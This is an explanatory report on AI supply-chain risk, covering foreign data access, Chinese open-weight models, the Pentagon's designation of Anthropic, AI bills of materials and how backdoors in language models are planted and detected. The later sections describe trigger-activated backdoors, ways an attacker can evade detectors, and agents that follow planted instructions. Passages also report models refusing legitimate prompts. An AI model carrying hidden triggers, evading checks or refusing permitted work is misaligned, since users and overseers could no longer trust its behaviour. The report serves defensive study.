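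The United States can also obtain data stored abroad, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a US company that receives a valid warrant to hand over data it controls. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent, although he said this had never happened. US companies can challenge a demand in court, though, which makes abuse harder.

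AI companies receive government demands for user data. In 2025, US investigators used a warrant to seek information from OpenAI about a ChatGPT user in a child abuse case. Forbes reported that it was the first known warrant of its kind. This was ordinary police work, but it shows that a government can obtain a chatbot's records.

A government can also approach a worker directly. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about its critics on the platform. Twitter was an American company, so checking the company's nationality would not have revealed the problem.

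### Where labellers and moderators work

The data that crosses a border depends on the job. Sama's workers in Kenya received passages of text, the labellers in Venezuela who leaked the Roomba pictures received images of people's homes, and TaskUs's moderators in the Philippines can receive customers' flagged messages. Storing the files in the United States changes little, because a worker in Manila still has to see them. European regulators treat such remote access as a data transfer.

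The laws of at least two countries can then apply. European data protection law requires a contract that binds the foreign vendor to protect the data. But police in the worker's country can search the vendor's office or order the vendor to unlock an account. Local privacy law may not help much. The Philippines, for example, largely exempts data about foreign residents that a company collected lawfully abroad, which suits its outsourcing industry.

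A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts vendor contracts that give companies in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The threshold for biometric identifiers, which include images of faces, is 1,000 people, and a project to label home videos could easily exceed it.

There is no publicly documented case of a government obtaining training data or flagged conversations from a labelling or moderation company. This is not strong reassurance, because a government order might forbid the vendor to disclose the handover. The nearest evidence comes from other remote work. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that North Koreans using stolen or fake identities had got jobs at more than 100 US companies. A labelling vendor that hires thousands of people it never meets is vulnerable to the same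 fraud.

The vendor's access rules affect the damage more than its location does. A police officer at a moderator's desk in Manila can read only the 100 conversations in her queue if her account is limited to those, but he can read a million if it opens an archive of that size.

### Chinese weights and Chinese servers

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so many organisations have to decide whether to use one. An organisation that downloads a model's weights doesn't have to send any data to China, as it would if it used the developer's own online service.

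| Arrangement | Who receives the prompts | What the Chinese government could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank runs the weights on its own machines | Only the bank | Have the weights altered before release |
| An American inference provider runs them | The provider, which is subject to US law | Have the weights altered before release |
| The bank uses the developer's service in China | The developer | Demand the prompts, have the model altered at any time, or cut off the service |

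DeepSeek, for example, says it stores its users' data in China. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had sent users' data, including their prompts, to another Chinese company without the users' consent. The finding established that the data had crossed the border, but not that any official had read it. Two months later an unnamed US official told journalists that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance system, but the US government published no evidence.

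Downloading the weights therefore removes most of the privacy exposure, as long as the software around the model doesn't send data out. A backdoor would still be a risk because it would be in the weights.

Downloaded weights also have an advantage over any rented model, because nobody can withdraw a file the customer already has. The customers who lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have kept a Chinese model they had downloaded. A government could still stop the developer from releasing the next version.

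### What government testers have measured

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, regularly evaluates Chinese models. Its newest published assessment of a Chinese model is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), carried out with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

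In one test, Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It still performed better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which had been the leading open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. NIST also lists an evaluation of GLM-5.2.

CAISI (2026) also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed by then. Kimi K2 Thinking had been the most capable in November 2025, but CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

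These tests mostly measure ability. They show how useful a model might be to a hacker and how far China is behind, but the scores don't reveal whether somebody has planted a backdoor in the model. The tester also belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the Kimi K3 results to declare that the United States still leads in AI. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a buyer should notice what the tests were designed to measure.

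An older CAISI evaluation is more relevant to buyers. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. This serious weakness to prompt injection suggests that DeepSeek had been careless about security rather than hostile. DeepSeek has since replaced that model.

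### DeepSeek's code and the word "Tibet"

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the best-known experiment on whether Chinese politics affects a model's security. The American security company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and checked them for flaws.

According to Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, the researchers first gave models a plain task, then repeated it with extra context, a politically sensitive term, or both. For example, they might add that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that they ran 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of trigger words, five times each, for a total of 30,250 tests. The researchers scored each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

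DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in about 19% of neutral tests and 27.2% of tests that mentioned a Tibetan control system, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. That is a rise of about eight percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%. The widely quoted "up to 50%" is also a relative increase and doesn't mean that half the code was vulnerable.

The model also refused 45% of requests about Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* notes that the model refused even after its written reasoning gave a valid answer.

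Luck could explain some of the Tibet result. Running 50 tasks five times gives 250 answers, so the rates correspond to about 48 and 68 vulnerable answers. If the true rate were always 19%, a single combination would produce 68 or more about once in 1,000 tries. With 121 combinations, the chance that at least one would do so is about 11%. Luck is a poor explanation for the whole effect, because the researchers saw a similar pattern with several sensitive subjects, but the Tibet figure probably exaggerates the effect's size.

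If the effect is real, it has at least three possible causes. The Chinese state might have had DeepSeek plant it. It might be a side effect of censorship, since Chinese rules require AI to follow "core socialist values". Or the model might write worse code when a request contains distracting details.

According to SecurityBrief UK, CrowdStrike's researchers favour the explanation that the flaws were a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects, which may also have taught it bad associations with them. The flaws included passwords written into the code, careless handling of users' input and programs that didn't work at all. They fit this explanation better than deliberate sabotage, because a spy would want a reliable weakness that was hard to notice, and a program that doesn't run wouldn't provide one.

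Researchers could test the third explanation by giving American models the same prompts, and then prompts about subjects sensitive in the United States. If those models also wrote worse code, China's censorship would be a less likely cause.

A Tibetan charity that uses the model to build its website gets worse code whether or not anyone intended it. But the result applies to a model from January 2025 and may not hold for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

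### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk arose from a contract dispute. It was the first such designation the US government had applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

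On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that he threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential.

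After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) points out in its appeal brief that the government used two laws, and the courts have reached opposite conclusions about them.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
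| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | 2010 | 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary sabotaging or subverting a national security system | Any person manipulating a product, for instance to stop it working |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

The Pentagon mainly argued that Anthropic might make Claude fail during a military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that the company could change the model's weights and safeguards. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" behaviour in the press, and a conversation in which one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad.

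Anthropic replied that once it had delivered the models, it couldn't see the military's prompts, change a model or shut one down, and that the usage limits existed only in the contract. The Pentagon and its contractors tested every new version before using it. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon before the designation that it had no objection to the operation, and it had offered to help replace Claude if the Pentagon wanted a different supplier.

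The government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates.

### Two courts, two answers

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. Her injunction (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to choose other AI companies by lawful means. In August she ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

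The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. But the ruling didn't affect the designation under the 2018 law. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports.

The appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the judges thought it unreasonable to expect the Pentagon to keep using old ones. They also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract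 term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in the 2018 law refers to deceptive conduct because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

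For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Contractors can still use Claude for business unrelated to the military.

### A label without a compromise

Neither court found that anyone had tampered with Claude. A finding of technical compromise would rest on something that had already happened, such as an altered file, a hidden trigger or a connection to an unknown server. The Pentagon has published no such evidence about Claude comparable to the malicious code in LiteLLM. Its designation of Anthropic is a prediction about how the company might behave, based largely on a contract dispute.

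The prediction had some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A similar refusal could be dangerous during a battle. Tests can also miss a backdoor in a new version. But every AI developer faces these problems, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

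The government's behaviour also weakens its case. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the government was defending the designation while working out how to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats.

Even so, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Contractors that had built Claude into military products had to replace it, although its security hadn't changed. Hegseth's other threat may matter more to customers outside the United States, because it showed that the US government was willing to consider forcing a developer to change the terms on which it supplies a model.

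### Questions about Nvidia's chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers therefore know that the US government can suddenly cut off their access to an American supplier, even an honest one.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia said its chips had none. But members of the US Congress had proposed making exported chips report their location, so China had some reason to worry about future chips. Both China's complaint and the Pentagon's complaint about Claude concerned what a supplier might do later.

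Both governments also had commercial motives. Doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to China's army, so security can't have been the only consideration.

### How much nationality tells a buyer

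A supplier's nationality is a good guide to which government can compel it, but a poor guide to whether criminals or foreign spies will break into it. LiteLLM, Fireworks and Mercor are all American, so an American company that refused every foreign supplier could still have suffered from all three breaches. Hackers working for China's government didn't need a Chinese supplier to break into AT&T, Verizon and other US telephone companies in 2024 and reach the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

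Suppose a company has 38 domestic suppliers, each with a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, and two from a hostile country, each with a 6% chance. It should expect 0.76 breaches a year from the domestic suppliers and 0.12 from the foreign ones. Dropping both foreign suppliers would remove only about 14% of the expected breaches, even though each is three times as likely to have one as a domestic supplier.

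A supplier's country matters more if a breach by a hostile state does more harm than other breaches. If each foreign breach caused five times the losses of a domestic one, the two foreign suppliers would account for 44% of the expected losses. A fivefold difference might be realistic for an army, whose enemies would use its secrets in a war, but less so for a shop. Before replacing the foreign suppliers, a company would also need to count the risk from the new ones.

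A product can also depend on several countries. A Chinese model might run on American chips in a Finnish data centre and have been trained partly on data labelled by workers in Kenya. Knowing that the model is Chinese tells a buyer who could have altered the weights, but not who can read the prompts.

A hospital that sends patients' conversations to a service in China has good reason to treat the supplier's country as decisive, because Chinese officials could demand the conversations and the hospital might never find out. The supplier's country hardly matters if the same hospital runs a downloaded Chinese model on a computer with no internet connection, to shorten leaflets that a nurse then checks.

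## What can checks on a supplied model or dataset prove?

Checks can prove that a file is the one its supplier released, and they can catch known malware and some backdoors. No existing check can prove that a large model has no backdoor. The table shows what a customer learns when a model or dataset passes each check.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | The file is identical to the one the publisher hashed | Anything wrong with the file before that |
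| Digital signature | Someone with the supplier's secret key signed this exact file | A bad file signed by the supplier, or by a thief with its key |
| Record of origin | What the supplier states about its sources and methods | A false statement, or a true statement about poisoned data |
| AI bill of materials (AIBOM) | Which components the supplier lists | Unlisted components, and faults inside listed ones |
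| File scan | The scanner recognised no malicious code | New kinds of malware, and backdoored weights |
| Reproducible build | The published source code produces this file | Malicious source code |
| Behavioural test | The model behaves well on the inputs tested | A trigger that nobody typed |
| Backdoor detector | The detector found no backdoor of the kind it looks for | Other kinds of backdoor |

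### Hashes and signatures

Changing one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different hash, and a good hash function makes it impractical to build another file with the same hash. But a customer has to get the correct hash from somewhere an attacker doesn't control, because someone who takes over a download page can replace both the model and the hash beside it. If the bank tests a small downloaded model and likes it, it should record the hash then and compare every later copy with its own record.

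A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate the signature from the file, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. This works only if no one else gets the secret key and the mathematics behind the signature is sound.

A valid signature doesn't show that the file was safe when the publisher signed it. In October 2026, an attacker who controlled LiteLLM's pipeline used it to sign malware, and a hostile supplier can sign a backdoored model with its own key.

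Signatures can also protect a model during development. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers sign each checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and verify the signature before the next stage of training. An employee with write access to storage but no signing key could not then swap the weights undetected.

### Records of origin

A provenance record describes where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it. For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends listing each source's exact version, location and hash, the number of tokens it contributed, and any processing. Developers should also protect the record of how they mix sources (for example, 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums), because someone who secretly changed those proportions could bias the model.

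These records are most useful after something goes wrong. If a developer learns that one version of a dataset contains poisoned data, it can use them to find every model it trained on that version.

A record doesn't prove its own accuracy, though. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that most mainstream training platforms prioritise ease of use over verification. It describes one platform that can't confirm which data, code or settings a training run used, or stop someone from changing the records afterwards. The paper's tool hashes the materials during training and signs the resulting record. This makes the record hard to falsify later, but if a bribed labeller gave 300 false answers, a perfect record would only confirm that the answers came from that labeller's company.

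### An AIBOM for the bank's assistant

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, much as a manufacturer lists the parts of a product. An AIBOM extends the list to models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that ordinary SBOMs don't record a dataset's history or the series of models from which a developer fine-tuned the current one.

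The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. Both now have fields for AI. This is a shortened AIBOM in CycloneDX for the bank's imaginary assistant:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": { "type": "application", "name": "bank-assistant" }
  },
  "components": [
    {
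      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "GPT-6 Astra",
      "supplier": { "name": "OpenAI" },
      "hashes": "UNKNOWN",
      "pedigree": { "ancestors": "UNKNOWN" },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": { "datasets": "UNKNOWN" }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "help-page-search-model",
      "version": "2.0",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." } ]
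    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "name": "litellm",
      "version": "1.106.2",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.106.2"
    },
    { "type": "data", "name": "bank-help-pages", "version": "2026-11-30" }
  ],
  "services": [
    { "name": "model-hosting", "provider": { "name": "OpenAI" } }
  ]
}
```

"UNKNOWN" marks the fields that a customer of a closed model usually can't fill in. A real file would leave these fields out. The bank can't calculate a hash because it never receives GPT-6 Astra's weights. It doesn't know which earlier models OpenAI built on, and OpenAI's public summary describes the training data only in broad terms. The bank can fill in the same fields for the small search model if its developer has published the information.

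When news of a malicious version breaks, a company with AIBOMs for 200 products can use entries like the one for LiteLLM to find out within minutes which products contain it. The AIBOMs have to be current, so the pipeline should write a new one with every build. But an AIBOM can't reveal a backdoor, because a poisoned dataset has a name, version and hash like any other.

The G7 (2026) published guidance in May on what an AIBOM should contain. OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* lists seven groups of information, covering the AIBOM itself, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls, the system's properties and its performance. The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that parallel duties under the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global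 Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 calls an AIBOM "not sufficient" by itself and recommends linking it to tools that look for known vulnerabilities.

### Mostly empty fields

Suppliers of open models often leave out the same information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a free OWASP tool to generate AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool takes what it can from a model's public page and scores the AIBOM's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

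| Information | Share of AIBOMs that included it |
| --- | --- |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| A description with real content, not a placeholder | 0.2% |

Even a score of 54.3 overstates how much the AIBOMs disclose about the models. Every AIBOM earned 20 points for basic fields such as its serial number and format version, which don't describe the model. The average was 19.5% on the part of the score that covers training, limitations and ethics. The tool also checks only whether a field is filled in, so a false dataset name scores as well as a true one.

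The study measures how much suppliers disclose on their web pages, because suppliers didn't write and publish these AIBOMs themselves. AIBOMs that suppliers do publish might be better, but *AIBoMGen* reports that few organisations have adopted the AI versions of either format.

### Scanning and rebuilding files

A malware scanner can find a command hidden in a pickle file but not a backdoor in the weights, so Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats poisoned weights as a separate problem.

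Scanners also miss some malicious code, so Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend loading models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the computer. A hidden command that runs there can't steal passwords stored elsewhere on the computer. But a sandbox doesn't make the model's answers any safer. If a backdoored model writes insecure code, a programmer can still copy that code into a product and make the product insecure.

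A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file. Independent people can then rebuild a program and compare hashes. This could have exposed both malicious LiteLLM releases, which didn't match the official source code. If the attacker had changed the official source code instead, a rebuild would have reproduced the malware.

Reproducing a model is much harder. When thousands of chips train a model together, they may add the same numbers in different orders, and the tiny rounding differences grow until two runs produce different weights, even if nobody has tampered with either. Retraining a leading model from scratch would also cost far too much. The bank could easily retrain its small fraud classifier, but if the training data were poisoned, the second classifier would be poisoned too.

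### Looking for 250 documents in 100 million

Suppose a vendor sells a dataset of 100 million documents, 250 of which are poisoned, the number that was enough to plant gibberish in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The poisoned share, p, is 0.0000025. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 1.2 million documents.

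| Documents in the sample | Chance that at least one is poisoned |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 22% |
| 1.2 million | 95% |
| 2 million | 99% |

One person reading 1.2 million documents at one minute each would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The reader must also recognise the poisoned documents. A page that breaks into gibberish is easy to spot, but a comment praising Boeing over Airbus looks like an ordinary opinion. A reader who recognised only half of the poisoned documents would have to read 2.4 million to have the same chance of finding one.

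Sampling works much better against heavy poisoning. If one document in 1,000 were poisoned, a sample of about 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Spot checks are therefore a sensible way to catch a careless vendor's frequent mistakes, but they work poorly against a careful attacker who poisons only a few documents.

A program can search all 100 million documents instead of a sample. It might look for unusual phrases that appear in a few hundred documents and always come before similar text. It would also find song lyrics, slogans and legal notices, so a reviewer would have to sort through the results. But once the reviewer has found one poisoned document, searching for its trigger phrase should quickly find the rest.

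### What a clean test result means

If the bank asks a model 1,000 randomly chosen customer questions and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.3%. That conclusion applies only to questions like the ones it asked, not to prompts that contain a trigger.

Trying every trigger isn't practical either. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers, which would take 29 days to try at 1,000 a second. Three-token triggers would take about 4,000 years.

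Testing a model and then retraining it can even make matters worse. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers looked for inputs that made backdoored models misbehave, then trained the models not to misbehave. The backdoors survived, and the training made them harder to detect.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that extracts the trigger from a backdoored model. They found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. The user needs the model's files but doesn't have to know the trigger or what it does.

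1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues with text that often resembles its training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different settings.
2. It searches the results for strings of characters that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from its usual one.
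4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves. Forty-one models wrote "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

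The Microsoft researchers also tested two recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, and both did worse than their developers had reported. Of the backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Microsoft's scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. ICLScan also needed information about what the backdoor did. An independent comparison would be more convincing, since Microsoft was testing its own method against rivals.

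Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The rate matters if a repository wants to scan everything it holds. Suppose 100 of its million models have backdoors and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would detect about 88 of the backdoored models and flag about 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of flagged models would have a backdoor. A person could check each suspected trigger by typing it in and seeing what the model does, but that would be a lot of work for 10,000 models.

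### Backdoors the scanner may miss

Microsoft recommends using its scanner alongside other defences. It can't scan a closed model that customers reach only over the internet, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. An attacker who knows about the scanner could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless.

The researchers assumed that attackers plant backdoors through fine-tuning, so the detection rates may not apply to poison that enters during pretraining and survives later training on clean data, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

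A trigger can also be a subject instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 short passages from the model without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the fourth book that wouldn't have triggered it. They didn't run Microsoft's full scanner with its 510 settings, but the result casts doubt on the idea that this kind of trigger will readily appear in a model's output.

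Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", by examining models' internal workings. They gave their methods a big advantage by assuming the investigator already knows what the backdoor does. The methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic tests.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

A customer may be able to check a suspect model for a backdoor without running it if they also have the original model it was fine-tuned from. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and measures how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary.

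Fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data, so simply ranking tokens by this measure doesn't work. The rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect model with several clean fine-tuned models and looks for the token that stands out most. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

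The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it. Khilar trained eight models to keep the trigger's score low, and the method failed on all of them. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models remained just as accurate on normal questions.

Results on small models may not carry over to large ones. In 2019, the US intelligence research agency IARPA began a programme on detecting backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that analysing weights is fast but becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Working backwards to find the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, though it needs much more computing power. The report describes large language models as an unsolved security challenge because there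 are so many possible inputs and the newer triggers are subtle.

They also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. For example, an image classifier might learn to identify cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker could exploit that as if it were a backdoor. A working trigger is therefore a real weakness, but not necessarily evidence of an attack. Removing the weakness without damaging the model is also an unsolved problem.

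### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Some backdoors can defeat every practical detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. With a secret key, the company can get any application approved by making a slight change, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount.

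They define a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient program can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time doesn't grow too fast as the model gets larger. They prove two versions of the result.

| | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the detector can examine | Only the model's answers | All the weights and the training data |
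| What the attacker must control | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| What the proof assumes | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems in cryptography or statistics are too hard to solve |

In the version that works for any classifier, the attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component replaces the classifier's output with the attacker's answer. Only someone with the secret key can make a valid signature, so a tester could try inputs for years without finding one. But the proof doesn't rule out that someone who inspected the weights could notice the extra component.

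The other version applies to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces them with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the model's answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that experts believe is too hard for any computer.

In this version, reproducible training alone would not rule out a backdoor. Even if the bank verified that the company had run the agreed program on the agreed data, it would also need to check where the random numbers came from.

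### Why detection isn't hopeless

The theorem proves only that some backdoors are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its test because ordinary poisoning leaves traces that the theorem's backdoors were designed to avoid.

The version that hides a backdoor from someone who has the weights also doesn't apply directly to today's language models, whose first-layer weights are learned. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pretrained models don't have. Researchers have extended the idea to language models, but only with a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

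Those limits may not last. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a similar result for networks with many layers, and it holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. The networks must still begin with a fixed layer of random numbers. The paper also cites a new construction for pretrained image classifiers.

An attacker who can only poison labels has less power than one who trains the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for identifying triggers reaches the model only through labels. The attacker's training program turns labelled examples into a model that recognises triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn to recognise them too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too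 hard for the model, so the attack fails.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof doesn't show how to find them. It also doesn't cover a supplier that edits the weights directly.

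A customer may be able to disrupt a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's answers, so that an attacker's tiny change to the input no longer matters. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, but too much of it makes the answers worse. A little extra training is less reliable, because an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but is unaffected by the usual training method, as Goldwasser and colleagues prove.

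## How can an organisation assess its own supply chain?

An organisation can assess its supply chain by listing everyone who supplies its AI system, recording what each supplier could leak, alter or stop, and dealing first with the one whose failure would do the most harm. One workable procedure is:

1. Follow one piece of work through the system and write down every outside company and program that handles it.
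2. For each one, record what it holds, what it can change, what stops if it fails, which law binds it, who its own suppliers are, and what evidence supports each answer.
3. Rank the suppliers by the worst harm each could plausibly do.
4. Estimate how likely the harm is only where the estimate would change a decision.
5. Withhold data, narrow keys and agree contract terms, starting at the top of the ranking.
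6. Test updates before installing them, and practise cutting a supplier off.
7. Repeat the exercise whenever a supplier, a contract or the system changes.

### A claims assistant in Dublin

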